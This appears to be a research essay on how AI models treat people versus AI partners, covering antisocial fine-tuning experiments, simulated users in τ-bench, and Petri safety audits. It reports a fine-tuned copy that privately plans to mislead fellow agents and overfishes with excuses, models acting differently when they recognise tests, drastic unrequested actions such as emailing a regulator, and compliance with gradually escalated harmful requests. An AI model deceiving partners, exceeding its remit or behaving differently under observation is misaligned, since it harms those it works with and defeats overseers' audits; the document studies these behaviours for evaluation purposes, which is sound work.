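The antisocial copies, which were given documents saying that human users exploit others, expected less from all three kinds of player than either the original Qwen or the prosocial copies did. The difference from the original Qwen was largest for AI agents, at $5.65, while the difference from the prosocial copies was largest for users of AI assistants, the group described in the documents.

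The amounts sent are harder to interpret. An antisocial copy forecast a loss on an AI agent, with $8.83 back for $10, yet it sent more than half of what it had. The original forecast a sizeable profit but sent about a dollar. The prosocial copies also sent more than the original, so the increase isn't specific to antisocial documents, and the difference between the two kinds of copy is a better measure. Prosocial copies sent more than antisocial ones to people and to users of AI assistants, and the difference was smaller for AI agents.

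A developer who tested these copies only on AI agents would have found that they expected less of those agents, and they also expected less of people. But the amounts they sent the agents would have led the developer to underestimate the effect on people. These figures are imprecise because there were three copies per condition. The antisocial copies sent AI agents $1.82 more than they sent people, but the standard error of that difference is about $1.34 if the two averages are treated as independent.

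### The same bad odds from a person and from a device

A model that sends little may distrust the other player, or it may have become reluctant to part with money. To tell these apart, the researchers ran a second version of the game in which a random device, rather than the other player, decided how much came back. The other player still received whatever the device didn't return. In both versions, the model saw the same amounts from ten past exchanges, which were either generous or exploitative.

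| Past returns | Who or what sets the return | Original | Prosocial | Antisocial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | A person | $6.21 | about $8.60 | $7.26 |
| Generous | A random device | $5.13 | $8.90 | $8.98 |
| Exploitative | A person | $3.93 | $4.30 | $0.08 |
| Exploitative | A random device | $3.64 | $5.40 | $7.19 |

After the exploitative record, the antisocial copies sent $0.08 when a person decided the return and $7.19 when a device did. They sent less in the first case because a person would make the choice. They were still willing to spend, and they didn't mind the other player getting rich, since that player kept the unreturned money in either case. The original Qwen treated the two cases almost the same.

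The antisocial copies weren't good judges of risk, though. They withheld money from a person who had returned little ten times but sent $7.19 to a device with the same record, which was just as poor an investment.

They distrusted the kind of person in the documents even more. After ten generous exchanges, they sent $7.26 to someone described only as a person and $3.66 to a regular user of AI assistants, although both had the same record. Prosocial copies sent about $8.60 to each.

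An AI agent might have intentions, unlike a random device, so this comparison doesn't show that the copies distrust humans and trust machines. The figures for AI agents come from games without any record of past play, so someone would have to give an AI agent the exploitative record to find out whether the copies would treat it like the person or like the device.

The team repeated the experiments on OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, an open model from another developer. As in Qwen, the antisocial copies sent less to an unfamiliar person than the prosocial copies did ($1.10 against $3.40), and after the exploitative record they sent more with a device than with a person ($3.50 against $1.50). But prosocial OLMo sent $6.50 with the device, so the antisocial copies did not take the bigger gamble, as they had in Qwen. Antisocial OLMo also expected slightly more back from an unfamiliar person than prosocial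 OLMo did ($13.20 against $12.60), the reverse of the Qwen result. This weakens the evidence on AI agents, because the clearest effect Qwen showed towards them was a fall in expectations.

### Five agents and a lake

The copies also played a fishing simulation with other models. Five agents share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches in private, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double:

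next month's stock = the smaller of 100 and 2 × (stock − total catch)

With a full lake, the group can take 50 tons a month indefinitely, or 10 tons each. The antisocial copies took 23.3 tons on average in the first month. If the other four agents take 10 each, 36.7 tons remain and grow back to only 73.4. The sustainable catch then falls to about 7.3 tons each, so any agent that keeps taking 10 is overfishing.

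| Group | Qwen groups that reached month 12 | Average months, Qwen | OLMo groups that reached month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five original models | 5 of 5 | 12.0 | 3 of 5 |
| Five prosocial copies | 6 of 15 | 9.3 | 0 of 15 |
| Five antisocial copies | 0 of 15 | 1.1 | 0 of 15 |
| Four originals and one prosocial copy | 14 of 15 | 11.7 | 7 of 15 |
| Four originals and one antisocial copy | 0 of 15 | 3.7 | 0 of 15 |

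A single antisocial copy ruined every group it joined, in both model families. In every Qwen run it wrote a private plan in the first month to mislead the others, and it caught more than it had promised 82% of the time. In one run, playing a fisherman called Luke, it took 30 tons and then agreed to a limit of 10. It privately settled on 12 because the excess "can be easily explained away", and told the others that it hadn't meant to upset the balance. The lake collapsed in month 4. The simulation prompted the copy to write these private plans, so they don't prove a motive, but its catches fit them.

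Fine-tuning on prosocial documents didn't make Qwen more cooperative. Groups of five copies of the original model always lasted the year, while groups of five prosocial copies usually didn't. Fine-tuning also made some copies prone to writing articles or badly formatted answers in the middle of the game, and brief repair training reduced this problem but didn't eliminate it. Such damage may explain part of the decline among the prosocial groups, but it is a less likely explanation when a copy takes more than twice its share and gives an excuse.

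All the players were language models, so the simulation is bot-to-bot behaviour in the usual sense. But the agents were called John, Kate, Jack, Emma and Luke, and a Mayor reported the catches, so a copy that had learned to distrust people may have taken the other agents for people. The trust game is better evidence that the training affected behaviour towards AI agents as such, because its prompt described the other player as an AI agent. The fishing simulation better supports the more practical point that a model's beliefs about humans can ruin its work with other models, whatever it takes them to be.

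### Was it a change of persona?

Under *the persona selection model*, the obvious explanation is that the documents changed the Assistant's character, which then affected how it treated everyone. The wide range of effects supports this. The researchers tried to test a version of this explanation with the Assistant Axis.

All four kinds of copy had moved away from the original Qwen along the axis, and the antisocial copies had moved furthest. Capping that movement widened the gap between what prosocial and antisocial copies sent, from $1.77 ($5.78 versus $4.01) to $2.26 ($5.55 versus $3.29). If the movement had caused the difference in how they played, capping it should have narrowed the gap. The copies' stated beliefs about users hardly changed after capping.

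The researchers also found a persona direction that separates prosocial from antisocial copies, with caregiver and altruist towards one end and saboteur and spy towards the other. Pushing models along the combined persona direction changed the money sent by at most $0.09.

These results count against the idea that the antisocial copies behaved badly because they had stopped being the Assistant, though the researchers warn that capping may not have removed every change of persona. The results do less damage to the theory as a whole, since an Assistant can stay in character and believe that its users are crooks. Marks and colleagues describe a model trained on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, so the statements were enough to change the character's behaviour. But the theory fits either result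 of the capping test, so this one gives it little support. The test also used partners described as people or as users of AI assistants, so it doesn't show how the effect reached AI agents.

The antisocial documents might have worked by depicting assistants that help with bad deeds. To test this, the team generated a new antisocial set that mostly left out how assistants behave. Copies trained on it held the same beliefs about users and ruined every lake, but they were far more generous when they could get nothing in return, giving a person $9.39, compared with $3.02 from the first antisocial copies. Gloomy text in general is a poorer explanation, because copies trained on sad stories of frost, illness and bad luck sent less money but weren't suspicious of users who made harmless requests.

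### Training on AIs, testing on people

The documents in the main experiment were about human users, and some of the effect carried over to AI agents. A developer who retrains a model on its dealings with other AIs needs evidence that the effect carries over from AI agents to humans, which this result doesn't guarantee. Distrust of people could spread to anything that acts like a person, even if distrust of AI agents doesn't spread to people.

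In one of the control conditions in *Social Priors*, the team trained further copies of Qwen on texts about AI systems that misbehave. These copies kept roughly the original's view of human users and its alignment rating. Yet they predicted that an unfamiliar person would return only $7.52, down from the original's $11.30, and that an AI agent would return $9.86, down from $14.48. The $3.78 drop for people was larger than the drop caused by the documents about exploitative users, although with three copies of each, that ordering could be chance. The amount the copies sent to a person rose from $1.54 to $2.90, so here too the predicted return is a poor guide to how much a model sends.

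Exposing a model to text about AI misconduct is very different from training it to mistreat other AIs. A direct test would train copies of a model on negotiations in which they mislead their partner. Every copy would get the same transcripts, but the partner would be labelled as an AI for some copies and as a person for others. Half of each group would also have instructions that permit bluffing. The researchers would then measure how often each copy misleads people and AIs in a different task. If Marks and colleagues' school-play analogy holds, copies with permission to bluff should stay fairly honest with people, unlike copies that learned to mislead AIs without permission. If models have strong audience-specific personas, the partner's label should affect the results more than the permission does.

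## Replacing the simulated customer with a person

In the *Social Priors* experiments, people appeared only as characters in a prompt. Tests of customer-service agents allow a more direct comparison because they already pair an agent with a language model that plays the customer. Researchers can replace that model with a person and leave the agent and its tasks unchanged.

Two teams published studies of this kind in 2026, both using the τ-bench benchmark. Its agent works for an airline or an online shop, can look up and change records in a database, and must follow company policy. The customer has a short brief, such as exchanging a keyboard for one with clicky switches, with a fallback if the shop has none. At the end, a program checks whether the database is in the one correct state.

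For the larger study, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, 2026) recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers. The participants covered all 165 tasks three times, with different people each time. The agent was always GPT-5.2. The researchers then ran the same tasks with 31 language models as the customer.

### Scoring an imitation

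Zhou and colleagues rate each simulator with a User-Sim Index, the average of six scores out of 100. Four describe the simulated customer's behaviour: its style, how it gives out information, how it handles uncertainty and questions, and how it reacts when things go wrong. The fifth measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's. The sixth measures whether the agent succeeds about as often with the simulator as with people.

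The behaviour scores compare rates. If a simulator does something at rate *M* and people do it at rate *H*, the score is 100 × 2 min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*). GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns and people in 15.3%, which gives about 48 for politeness. The best simulator overall was DeepSeek-V3.1:

(45.1 + 86.6 + 74.5 + 87.6 + 74.3 + 88.1) / 6 ≈ 76.0

When the researchers compared the groups of people with one another in the same way, they got 92.7, which is a more realistic ceiling than 100. Newer models weren't reliably better at playing people. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, well below the much older GPT-4o-mini at 72.1.

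The sixth score comes from a calibration error. The researchers sort tasks into bands by difficulty, find the gap between the agent's success with simulated and real customers in each band, ignore its sign, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more tasks. They adapted the measure from Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, the other τ-bench study. In the hardest band of that study, the agent succeeded 0% of the time with simulated customers and 30.8% with Americans. In a moderate band, the figures were 60% and 39.0%. With equal weights, the calibration error for these two bands is:

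(|0 − 30.8| + |60 − 39.0|) / 2 = 25.9 points

If the signs stayed in, the two gaps would mostly cancel, and the simulator would look only 5 points off.

### An easier customer

GPT-5.2 completed 63.6% of tasks with people. Its rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with one of them. A firm that relied on that simulator would expect about 22 failures in every 100 conversations and get about 36. Some of this 14-point gap is probably due to chance, since 77.8% is the highest of many results. But the rate with people may be too high, because the researchers kept only conversations in which an automated judge rated the participant as having played the role properly, and real customers can be more careless.

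The transcripts show that simulated customers are easier to serve because they write fuller replies and tend to give more of their information at the start. A person who wanted to return an air purifier answered a request for a name and postcode with "Daiki Johnson 80273", and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote full sentences and finished in three. About 29% of people's turns had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. On a sample of 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini used 43% of its words in its first two turns, while people used 32%.

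The simulators rarely objected when the agent made a mistake. When it pulled up the wrong booking, one person replied "Wrong reservation", and then sent the same words again. In the same task, GPT-4o apologised and asked the agent to add three bags to a booking the agent had just described as a different trip. Across all its turns, GPT-4o switched to an alternative request 19.1% of the time, compared with 8.4% for people. Zhou and colleagues counted such reactions by matching words in every turn, whether or not the agent had just made an error, so the counts show that the simulated customer was more compliant in general but don't measure how often it let a mistake pass.

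A low success rate doesn't prove that a simulated customer is realistic either. The agent did worse with four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or human behaviour than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues think these models were bad at following their instructions. One of them sometimes began by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

A simulator can also match the human success rate without behaving like a person. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's calibration error was 0.081 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same as the error between groups of people, but its index was only 60.3. With 31 simulators, one might match the human success rates by chance. Even if the match isn't due to chance, it may not hold with a different agent, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet's simulated customers didn't cause failures in the way people did.

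Telling the simulator to be more realistic didn't solve the problem. The researchers asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration after errors. It became less polite, which brought it closer to people, but the share of turns in which it expressed uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29. The researchers tested one prompt on 50 tasks, so a better prompt might still help.

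All these success rates come from the program that checks the database, but human customers judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the program marked as failures. Simulated customers were also a poor substitute for people's opinions. On a three-step scale from "no" to "yes", GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 steps higher than people did.

### Harder messages or a different manner?

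A real customer could lower the agent's success rate because people write messages that are harder to act on, or because the agent might behave differently when it takes its partner for a person, as GPT-5 did with its overseers. Zhou and colleagues measured the combined effect on success, but their evidence about causes concerns only how the customers wrote, because they scored the customer's turns and not the agent's. They also kept the agent's side of the set-up the same, so the agent could have recognised an AI customer only from the text.

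Separating the two causes would require another experiment. A researcher could take a real conversation up to some point, rewrite the customer's messages in a simulator's polished style without changing any facts, and compare how the agent replies to each version. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) uses a similar method to test the customer's side. It gives a simulator the start of a real conversation and compares its next message with the real customer's.

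Seshadri and colleagues recorded how often their agent, GPT-4o, used polite expressions such as "please" or "sorry". It did so in 52.0% of its turns with simulated customers and 41.1% of its turns with people. Anyone who judged the agent only from the simulated conversations would therefore have overestimated how polite it was to people.

GPT-4o may have been more polite to simulated customers only because they were more polite themselves, using polite expressions in 39.2% of turns against 19.9% for people. The study's nine groups of participants don't fit that explanation well, because the agent tended to be slightly less polite to the more polite groups (a correlation of about −0.7). But nine group averages within a narrow range are weak evidence, so the extra politeness could still come from the customer's wording, from something else in the text that marks it as an AI's, or from both.

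The conversations also failed for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers, but only 24.5% of those with people. With people, the customer was most often the source of failure, for example through a misunderstanding or a request that was only partly followed up. A developer who studied the simulated failures would work on the agent's execution and might miss the more common problem of getting a clear request from a person.

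In an earlier comparison, *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) collected 2,124 conversations with 146 people and 1,856 with simulated users. The conversations were about planning a trip, a meal, a gift or a course of study.

| | Simulated users | People |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a polite tone | 99.8% | 4.7% |
| Conversations with only positive feedback | 99.6% | 25.1% |
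| Conversations in which the user promised to follow the advice | 95.6% | 13.6% |
| Average length of a user's turn, in tokens (word fragments) | 178 | 37 |
| Average length of an assistant's turn, in tokens | 496 | 1,308 |

In the last row, people wrote much less than the simulated users and got much longer answers. This may be due to differences between the assistants rather than how they treat people, because the simulated users always talked to OpenAI's GPT models, while the people talked to a mixture that also included Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. People also reported more false statements in the assistant's answers, but they judged their own conversations, while outside annotators judged the simulated ones.

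### Whom the simulator fits worst

A simulated customer may predict an agent's success well for some people and badly for others. Seshadri and colleagues tested this on 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks, with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They divided the Americans into White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Most groups had about 40 people, and each person completed four tasks.

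| Participants | Agent's success | Calibration error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| AAVE, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| AAVE, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |

The researchers chose equal numbers of tasks at six difficulty levels, from 0% to 100% success with simulated customers, so the simulated average was 50%. Across all ages, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English, almost matching that average. But the calibration error for these speakers was 11.7 points, because the simulated success rates were too low for some tasks and too high for others. With AAVE speakers, the agent succeeded 39.4% of the time, more than ten points below the simulated average.

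The gap between the two American groups remained after the researchers allowed for age, education and experience with AI. It was widest among older people, but only 22 AAVE speakers in the study were over 55. The differences in success between countries were not statistically significant. The agent more often took the right kind of action but got the details wrong when talking to AAVE speakers (39.0% of tasks, compared with 25.2%). The study doesn't show which features of their messages led to this.

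Some of the calibration error would probably appear even with a perfect simulator. The hardest level contains tasks that the agent failed in all five of its trial runs. An agent that completes a task 20% of the time will fail it five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so new runs with the same simulator would probably produce some successes at this level too. This doesn't explain the differences between groups, because the researchers compared every group with the same simulated results.

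Seshadri and colleagues also tried two new prompts, and each made the simulator a better stand-in for some groups and a worse one for others. Asking the simulator to use polite phrases sparingly reduced the calibration error by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers and 6.2 for Indians, but raised it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulator a local name and city reduced the error by 7.9 points for Indians, raised it by 8.6 for Kenyans, and made almost no difference for Nigerians.

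### Two copies that understand each other

In customer service, both sides already share most of the words they need. A game with abstract shapes tests whether partners can develop a shared vocabulary. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) uses tangrams, ambiguous figures made of simple geometric pieces. One player describes a figure, and the other picks it out of a grid of ten. The players take turns describing for 50 rounds, so every figure comes up five times, and they learn after each round whether the choice was right.

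Two people who play this game usually settle on short names for the figures. They might start with a long description of a dancer's arms and legs and end up saying "leaping dancer". The researchers call these names conventions, and they looked for three signs of them: more correct choices, shorter descriptions, and more words in common between successive descriptions of the same figure. To measure the overlap in words, they divided the number of words that appear in both descriptions by the number that appear in either. "Ice skater facing left" and "ice skater" share two words out of four, which gives 0.5.

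The study compared pairs of people, pairs of GPT-5 copies, and mixed pairs. GPT-5 got the same instructions as the people, apart from formatting details, and nobody told the players whether their partner was human.

| Pair | Correct choices, first ten rounds | Correct choices, later | Words per description, first and last ten rounds | Word overlap, last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20, then 6 | 0.43 |
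| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 58, then 56 | About twice that of two people |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | About 70% | About 30 at the end | 0.30 |

The two copies of GPT-5 began about as badly as the mixed pairs, then overtook even the pairs of people. Their success at building a shared vocabulary did not predict how GPT-5 does with a person. The copies' descriptions also stayed long and mostly geometric, while people preferred comparisons, such as calling a figure a skater.

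GPT-5 also seems to have adapted less to people. When a description had worked, players generally stayed closer to it the next time the figure came up. The researchers found this for every combination except GPT-5 describing to a person, where the effect wasn't significant. But people also wrote longer messages to GPT-5 than to other people, and 83% of those who played with it thought their partner was an AI. The study therefore can't attribute the failure to one side of the pair.

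In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues tried to fix the problem with a prompt that told GPT-5 to use comparisons, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. They refined this prompt by running games between copies of GPT-5 until the descriptions looked like people's. With the final prompt, copies playing each other were brief, accurate and consistent. With human partners, the prompt made descriptions as short as people's and somewhat improved accuracy, but accuracy and word overlap stayed well below the levels of all-human pairs. The share of partners who thought they were playing with a human rose from 12% to 59%.

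This is a small test of whether changing a model's behaviour with AIs also changes its behaviour with people. The model improved with people too, but much less than it did with AIs. If the researchers had stopped after the games between copies, they would have thought the problem was solved.

The pairs of AIs in this study were always copies of one model, which share training data and habits of interpretation. GPT-5 might also struggle with a model from another company, in which case the problem would be unfamiliar partners in general rather than people in particular. Jones and colleagues also cite a similar 2026 study by Zeng and colleagues, in which neither the mixed pairs nor the AI pairs formed conventions. That study used pictures of baskets and kept one player as the describer throughout.

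### Ranking agents and estimating rates

Simulated users can put agents in the wrong order, because an easy customer doesn't help every agent equally. This weakens a common defence of simulated users, which is that the ranking can be right even if the success rates are wrong. An agent that is bad at asking questions benefits most from customers who volunteer everything. Suppose, as an invented example, that 90% of simulated customers give all their details at once but only 40% of people do. The simulation would then favour that agent.

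| | Invented agent P | Invented agent Q |
|---|---|---|
| Success when the customer gives all the details at once | 80% | 72% |
| Success when the agent has to ask for them | 50% | 66% |
| Success with simulated customers | 77% | 71% |
| Success with people | 62% | 68% |

The simulator picks P, but Q would serve people better. Neither τ-bench study can show how often this happens, because the people in each study dealt with only one agent. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their work with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, and the order of five simulators stayed broadly the same. But this ranks simulators, not agents, and they collected no new human conversations for it.

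The best support for using simulators to rank models comes from *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of preferences in which 530 people from 52 countries talked to four models without knowing which was which. GPT-4o then played each participant, using a profile from an earlier survey, and judged the same four models. The simulated participants reproduced the overall ranking. They were much worse at predicting what a particular person would prefer, and their judgements matched people's far less closely than people's own judgements matched each other. They also chose different topics and were more swayed by a model's position on the screen.

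That result supports coarse rankings of models by popularity. However, with only four models, a random ordering would be right one time in 24. The ranking also measured how much people liked the models, which may not match how the models behave. A developer could reasonably start with simulated users to learn which version most users will prefer, but not to learn whether a specific group will be well served.

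Evaluators also can't tell which simulator will rank agents best by testing realism alone. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, compared six simulators on 351 real sessions in which people worked with agents on things like web apps and games. The simulator that behaved most like the users was not the one whose results best matched a reference ranking of the agents.

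The same researchers damaged a simulator in ten ways to test whether existing quality checks would detect the changes. One change made the simulated user favour a particular agent by excusing its errors and giving it warmer feedback. This altered the agents' ranking, but all three sets of checks from earlier studies missed it. The researchers' own checks detected all ten changes, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers also chose the changes. Favouritism matters in practice because language models can prefer their own output, and a simulator may come from the same company as one of the agents.

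Training on records of real people can make simulators more useful. In *PARASTUDENT*, Niousha, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) trained models on thousands of programming attempts by university students who had received feedback from an AI tutor. They then tested whether the simulators could identify when real students had made good use of the feedback. Given one such case and one where students had made less use of it, the best simulator would rank the two correctly about 80% of the time. Models that were only prompted would do so 51 to 58% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) also found that trained simulators' ratings of tutoring and writing assistants followed real users' ratings more closely than prompted simulators' ratings did.

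The data give much less support for using simulated customers to estimate rates. Changing only the model that played the customer moved GPT-4o's success on τ-bench's retail tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%. The error in a simulated rate also depends on who the customers are, so subtracting a fixed number of points won't correct it. Anyone who needs a rate, including a safety tester measuring how often a model harms its users, has to test the model with the kind of people concerned.

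Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking holds. That set must be larger when the agents perform similarly. With 100 human conversations for each of two agents that succeed around 65% of the time, a simple comparison would reliably detect only differences of about 19 percentage points or more. With 495 each, as many as Zhou, Sun and colleagues collected for their one agent, it could detect a difference of about 8 or 9 points, which is still often larger than the gap between agents near the top of a leaderboard.

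## Safety audits in which a model plays the user

The τ-bench researchers could recruit people to play customers because tasks like exchanging a keyboard are harmless. Before releasing a model to the public, developers also want to know whether it will help a user commit fraud, agree with a user's delusions or lie about its work. They often use audits in which another model writes the user's side of the conversation. Developers publish the findings in system cards as evidence about how a model behaves with users.

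### How a Petri audit works

Anthropic released Petri, an open-source auditing tool, in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The UK's AI Security Institute also uses it. The latest version, Petri 3.0, came out in May 2026, when Anthropic handed the tool to the non-profit Meridian Labs (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*).

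An audit uses three models: the target (the model under test), an auditor and a judge. The researcher provides a seed instruction describing what to test. In an invented example, the auditor's seed instruction is to find out whether a shop's support agent will admit that it sent a parcel to the wrong address.

The auditor writes a system prompt naming the shop the target works for and invents tools for the target, such as one that looks up orders. It then writes to the target as the customer. When the target looks up the order, there is no database, so the auditor makes up a record showing that the agent entered the wrong address. The target answers the customer, and the auditor writes the customer's next message. The auditor can also rewind the conversation and try a different approach, an action Anthropic included in the original design.

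Finally, the judge reads the transcript and scores it on qualities such as deceiving the user or cooperating with misuse. In the version that Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tested, each score *x* is a whole number from 1 to 10, which they convert to a scale from 0 to 1:

(*x* − 1) / 9

Ten transcripts average 0.1 on this scale if one scores 10 and the rest score 1, or if nine score 2 and one scores 1. An average of 0.1 therefore doesn't mean that the target misbehaved in 10% of conversations.

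The scores also depend on the seeds, since a set with more temptations will produce more misconduct. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) therefore warns that scores are mainly meaningful for comparing models, so it does not claim level agreement with real use. But a developer who uses Petri to decide which model is safer for people still needs rank agreement. For the 2.0 release, Anthropic ran 181 seeds with each of two auditors, and three judges scored the 362 transcripts for each target.

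The auditor model supplies the customer, the shop and its records, so a Petri audit is a conversation between bots. Petri 3.0 has an add-on called Dish, which runs the target with its real system prompt, inside the software it would use after release. This makes the target's surroundings more realistic, but a model still plays the user.

### Too good or too bad

If the target notices that the customer is artificial, it may do what it expects a tester to want. It might admit to misdirecting the parcel when it would have hidden the mistake from a real customer, which would make it look safer than it is. Or it may conclude that there is no parcel and nobody to hurt, and tell the lie that the scenario seems to call for, which would make it look more dangerous than it is. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes both possibilities, and Fable 5 reasoned in the second way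 about its simulated customers in Vending-Bench.

These errors can reverse the order of two models. Suppose that model R misleads people in 30% of conversations and model S in 20%. Each recognises half of its audits as tests and behaves in the other half as it does with people. R is always honest when it recognises a test, so it misleads the simulated user in 15% of all audits. S treats the tests it recognises as fiction and misleads the user in 40% of them, so its overall audit rate is 30%. R would therefore appear more honest in the audit, although S misleads people less often.

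Recognising a test is different from recognising an AI user. A target might identify a customer as a bot but classify the conversation as real use, since customers can send agents to shops. It might also classify the conversation as a test but identify the tester as a real person. Measures of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, usually cover only whether a conversation comes from a test or from real use. Li and colleagues dropped a question from an earlier set because it assumed that real use always involves a human. Their results therefore don't show how often a target mistakes the auditor for a person.

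### How often models recognise a test

Li and colleagues collected 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. Each model answered up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether it seemed to come from a genuine need. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation. The researchers calculated how often a randomly chosen evaluation would score higher than a randomly chosen real conversation, counting ties as half. This measure, called AUROC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

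The results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had the highest result within its company. But the models' judgements depended on who wrote the assistant's side as well as on signs of a test. In a separate comparison of real coding sessions, differences between the models that wrote that side accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores, and every model rated sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most realistic.

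A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about whether it is being tested unless prompted. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured both in OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by asking fresh copies of the model to classify its conversations and by searching its reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment.

| Source of the conversation | Classified as a test when asked | Mentioned an alignment test in its reasoning |
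|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% |
| Tests for reward hacking (gaming the scoring) | 100.00% | 1.20% |

The share of tests that GPT-5.2 recognised while taking them probably lies between the two columns. For reward hacking, that range is so wide that the share could be almost anything. Some of the real conversations that it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments, so a person can also trigger a model's test behaviour.

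Newer models mention tests more often. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports significantly more of these mentions than in earlier models, but only modest effects on behaviour so far. Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra mentioned tests much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Apollo Research, which tested Astra before release, thought this made Apollo's results much less useful. Midwittgenstein had the same problem with two models in the overseer study. OpenAI has also written that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of some alignment tests.

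Different measures of how often models mention being tested can show opposite trends. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 more often mentioned being tested than recent models did, while the Petri data showed it doing so less often. Anthropic seemed confident that the Petri result was wrong.

### What more realistic audits changed

Petri 2.0 introduced a realism filter. Before anything from the auditor reaches the target, another model checks it and sends it back for rewriting if it looks implausible. On Claude models, the filter reduced the score for stated evaluation awareness by a median of 37.2%. Rewriting the seeds reduced it by 21.7%, and the two changes together reduced it by 47.3%. These are relative reductions, so with both changes a score of 0.20 would fall to about 0.11.

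When the audits were made more realistic, most models misbehaved about as much as before, but several took fewer drastic actions that nobody had asked for. Anthropic's likely explanation, based on the transcripts, is that some models missed the opportunities for misconduct because the more realistic audits buried them in ordinary material. A lower misconduct score after an audit is made more realistic may therefore mean only that these opportunities have become harder to notice.

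Ahlqvist and colleagues went further and used copies of the target to improve the auditor's drafts. At each turn, the auditor drafted four possible messages or tool results. A copy of the target criticised each draft, the auditor revised it, and another copy chose whichever version looked more like real use. After two rounds of this, the copies chose one of the four. To measure realism, the researchers showed a copy of the target one audit and one real conversation and asked which was more realistic. A copy that couldn't tell them apart would choose the audit 50% of the time.

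| Target | Ordinary audit judged more realistic | Refined audit judged more realistic | Change in concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |

In a related run with a slightly different method, Sonnet 4.6's score for stated awareness fell from 0.13 to 0.02, while its score for concerning behaviour rose from 0.10 to 0.18.

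The refinement also changed what the auditor asked for, so the results don't necessarily mean that the Claude models had been on their best behaviour or that GPT-5.5 had been acting out a story. The auditor replaced blunt requests for harm with subtler ones that built up the harm gradually or placed it inside routine work. Sonnet 4.6 went along with these more often. Both Claude models also tended to give in to a sympathetic user who pushed back once. Much of GPT-5.5's earlier score came from drastic acts, such as emailing a regulator about evidence of wrongdoing when it couldn't reach a human. The refined audits no longer created that situation.

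The models may therefore have been responding to different requests, regardless of any awareness of being tested. Ahlqvist and colleagues also cite a study of Gemini agents in which measured sabotage fell almost to zero after researchers made the environment more realistic, but the researchers had also reduced the nudges to misbehave. To isolate the effect of awareness, a researcher would have to keep the request fixed and change only the clues that it comes from a test.

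Even the improved audits are easy to spot. Anthropic gave an auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code, and had Sonnet 4.5 judge whether the audits were more realistic than real use. Across five coding scenarios, the average share judged more realistic rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. Ahlqvist and colleagues also began audits with the human-written first message from each of 50 real coding sessions, and the auditor wrote the rest of the user's side. Even with the better of their two methods, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 judged the audit more realistic than the original session less than 20% of the time.

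### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried to avoid simulated users. In a method it described in December 2025 and later expanded, it takes a real ChatGPT conversation, removes the last reply and everything after it, and has a new model write a new one. A grading model then checks the new reply for misconduct. Real people wrote all the user's messages, so the method tests the new model on the kind of text people send.

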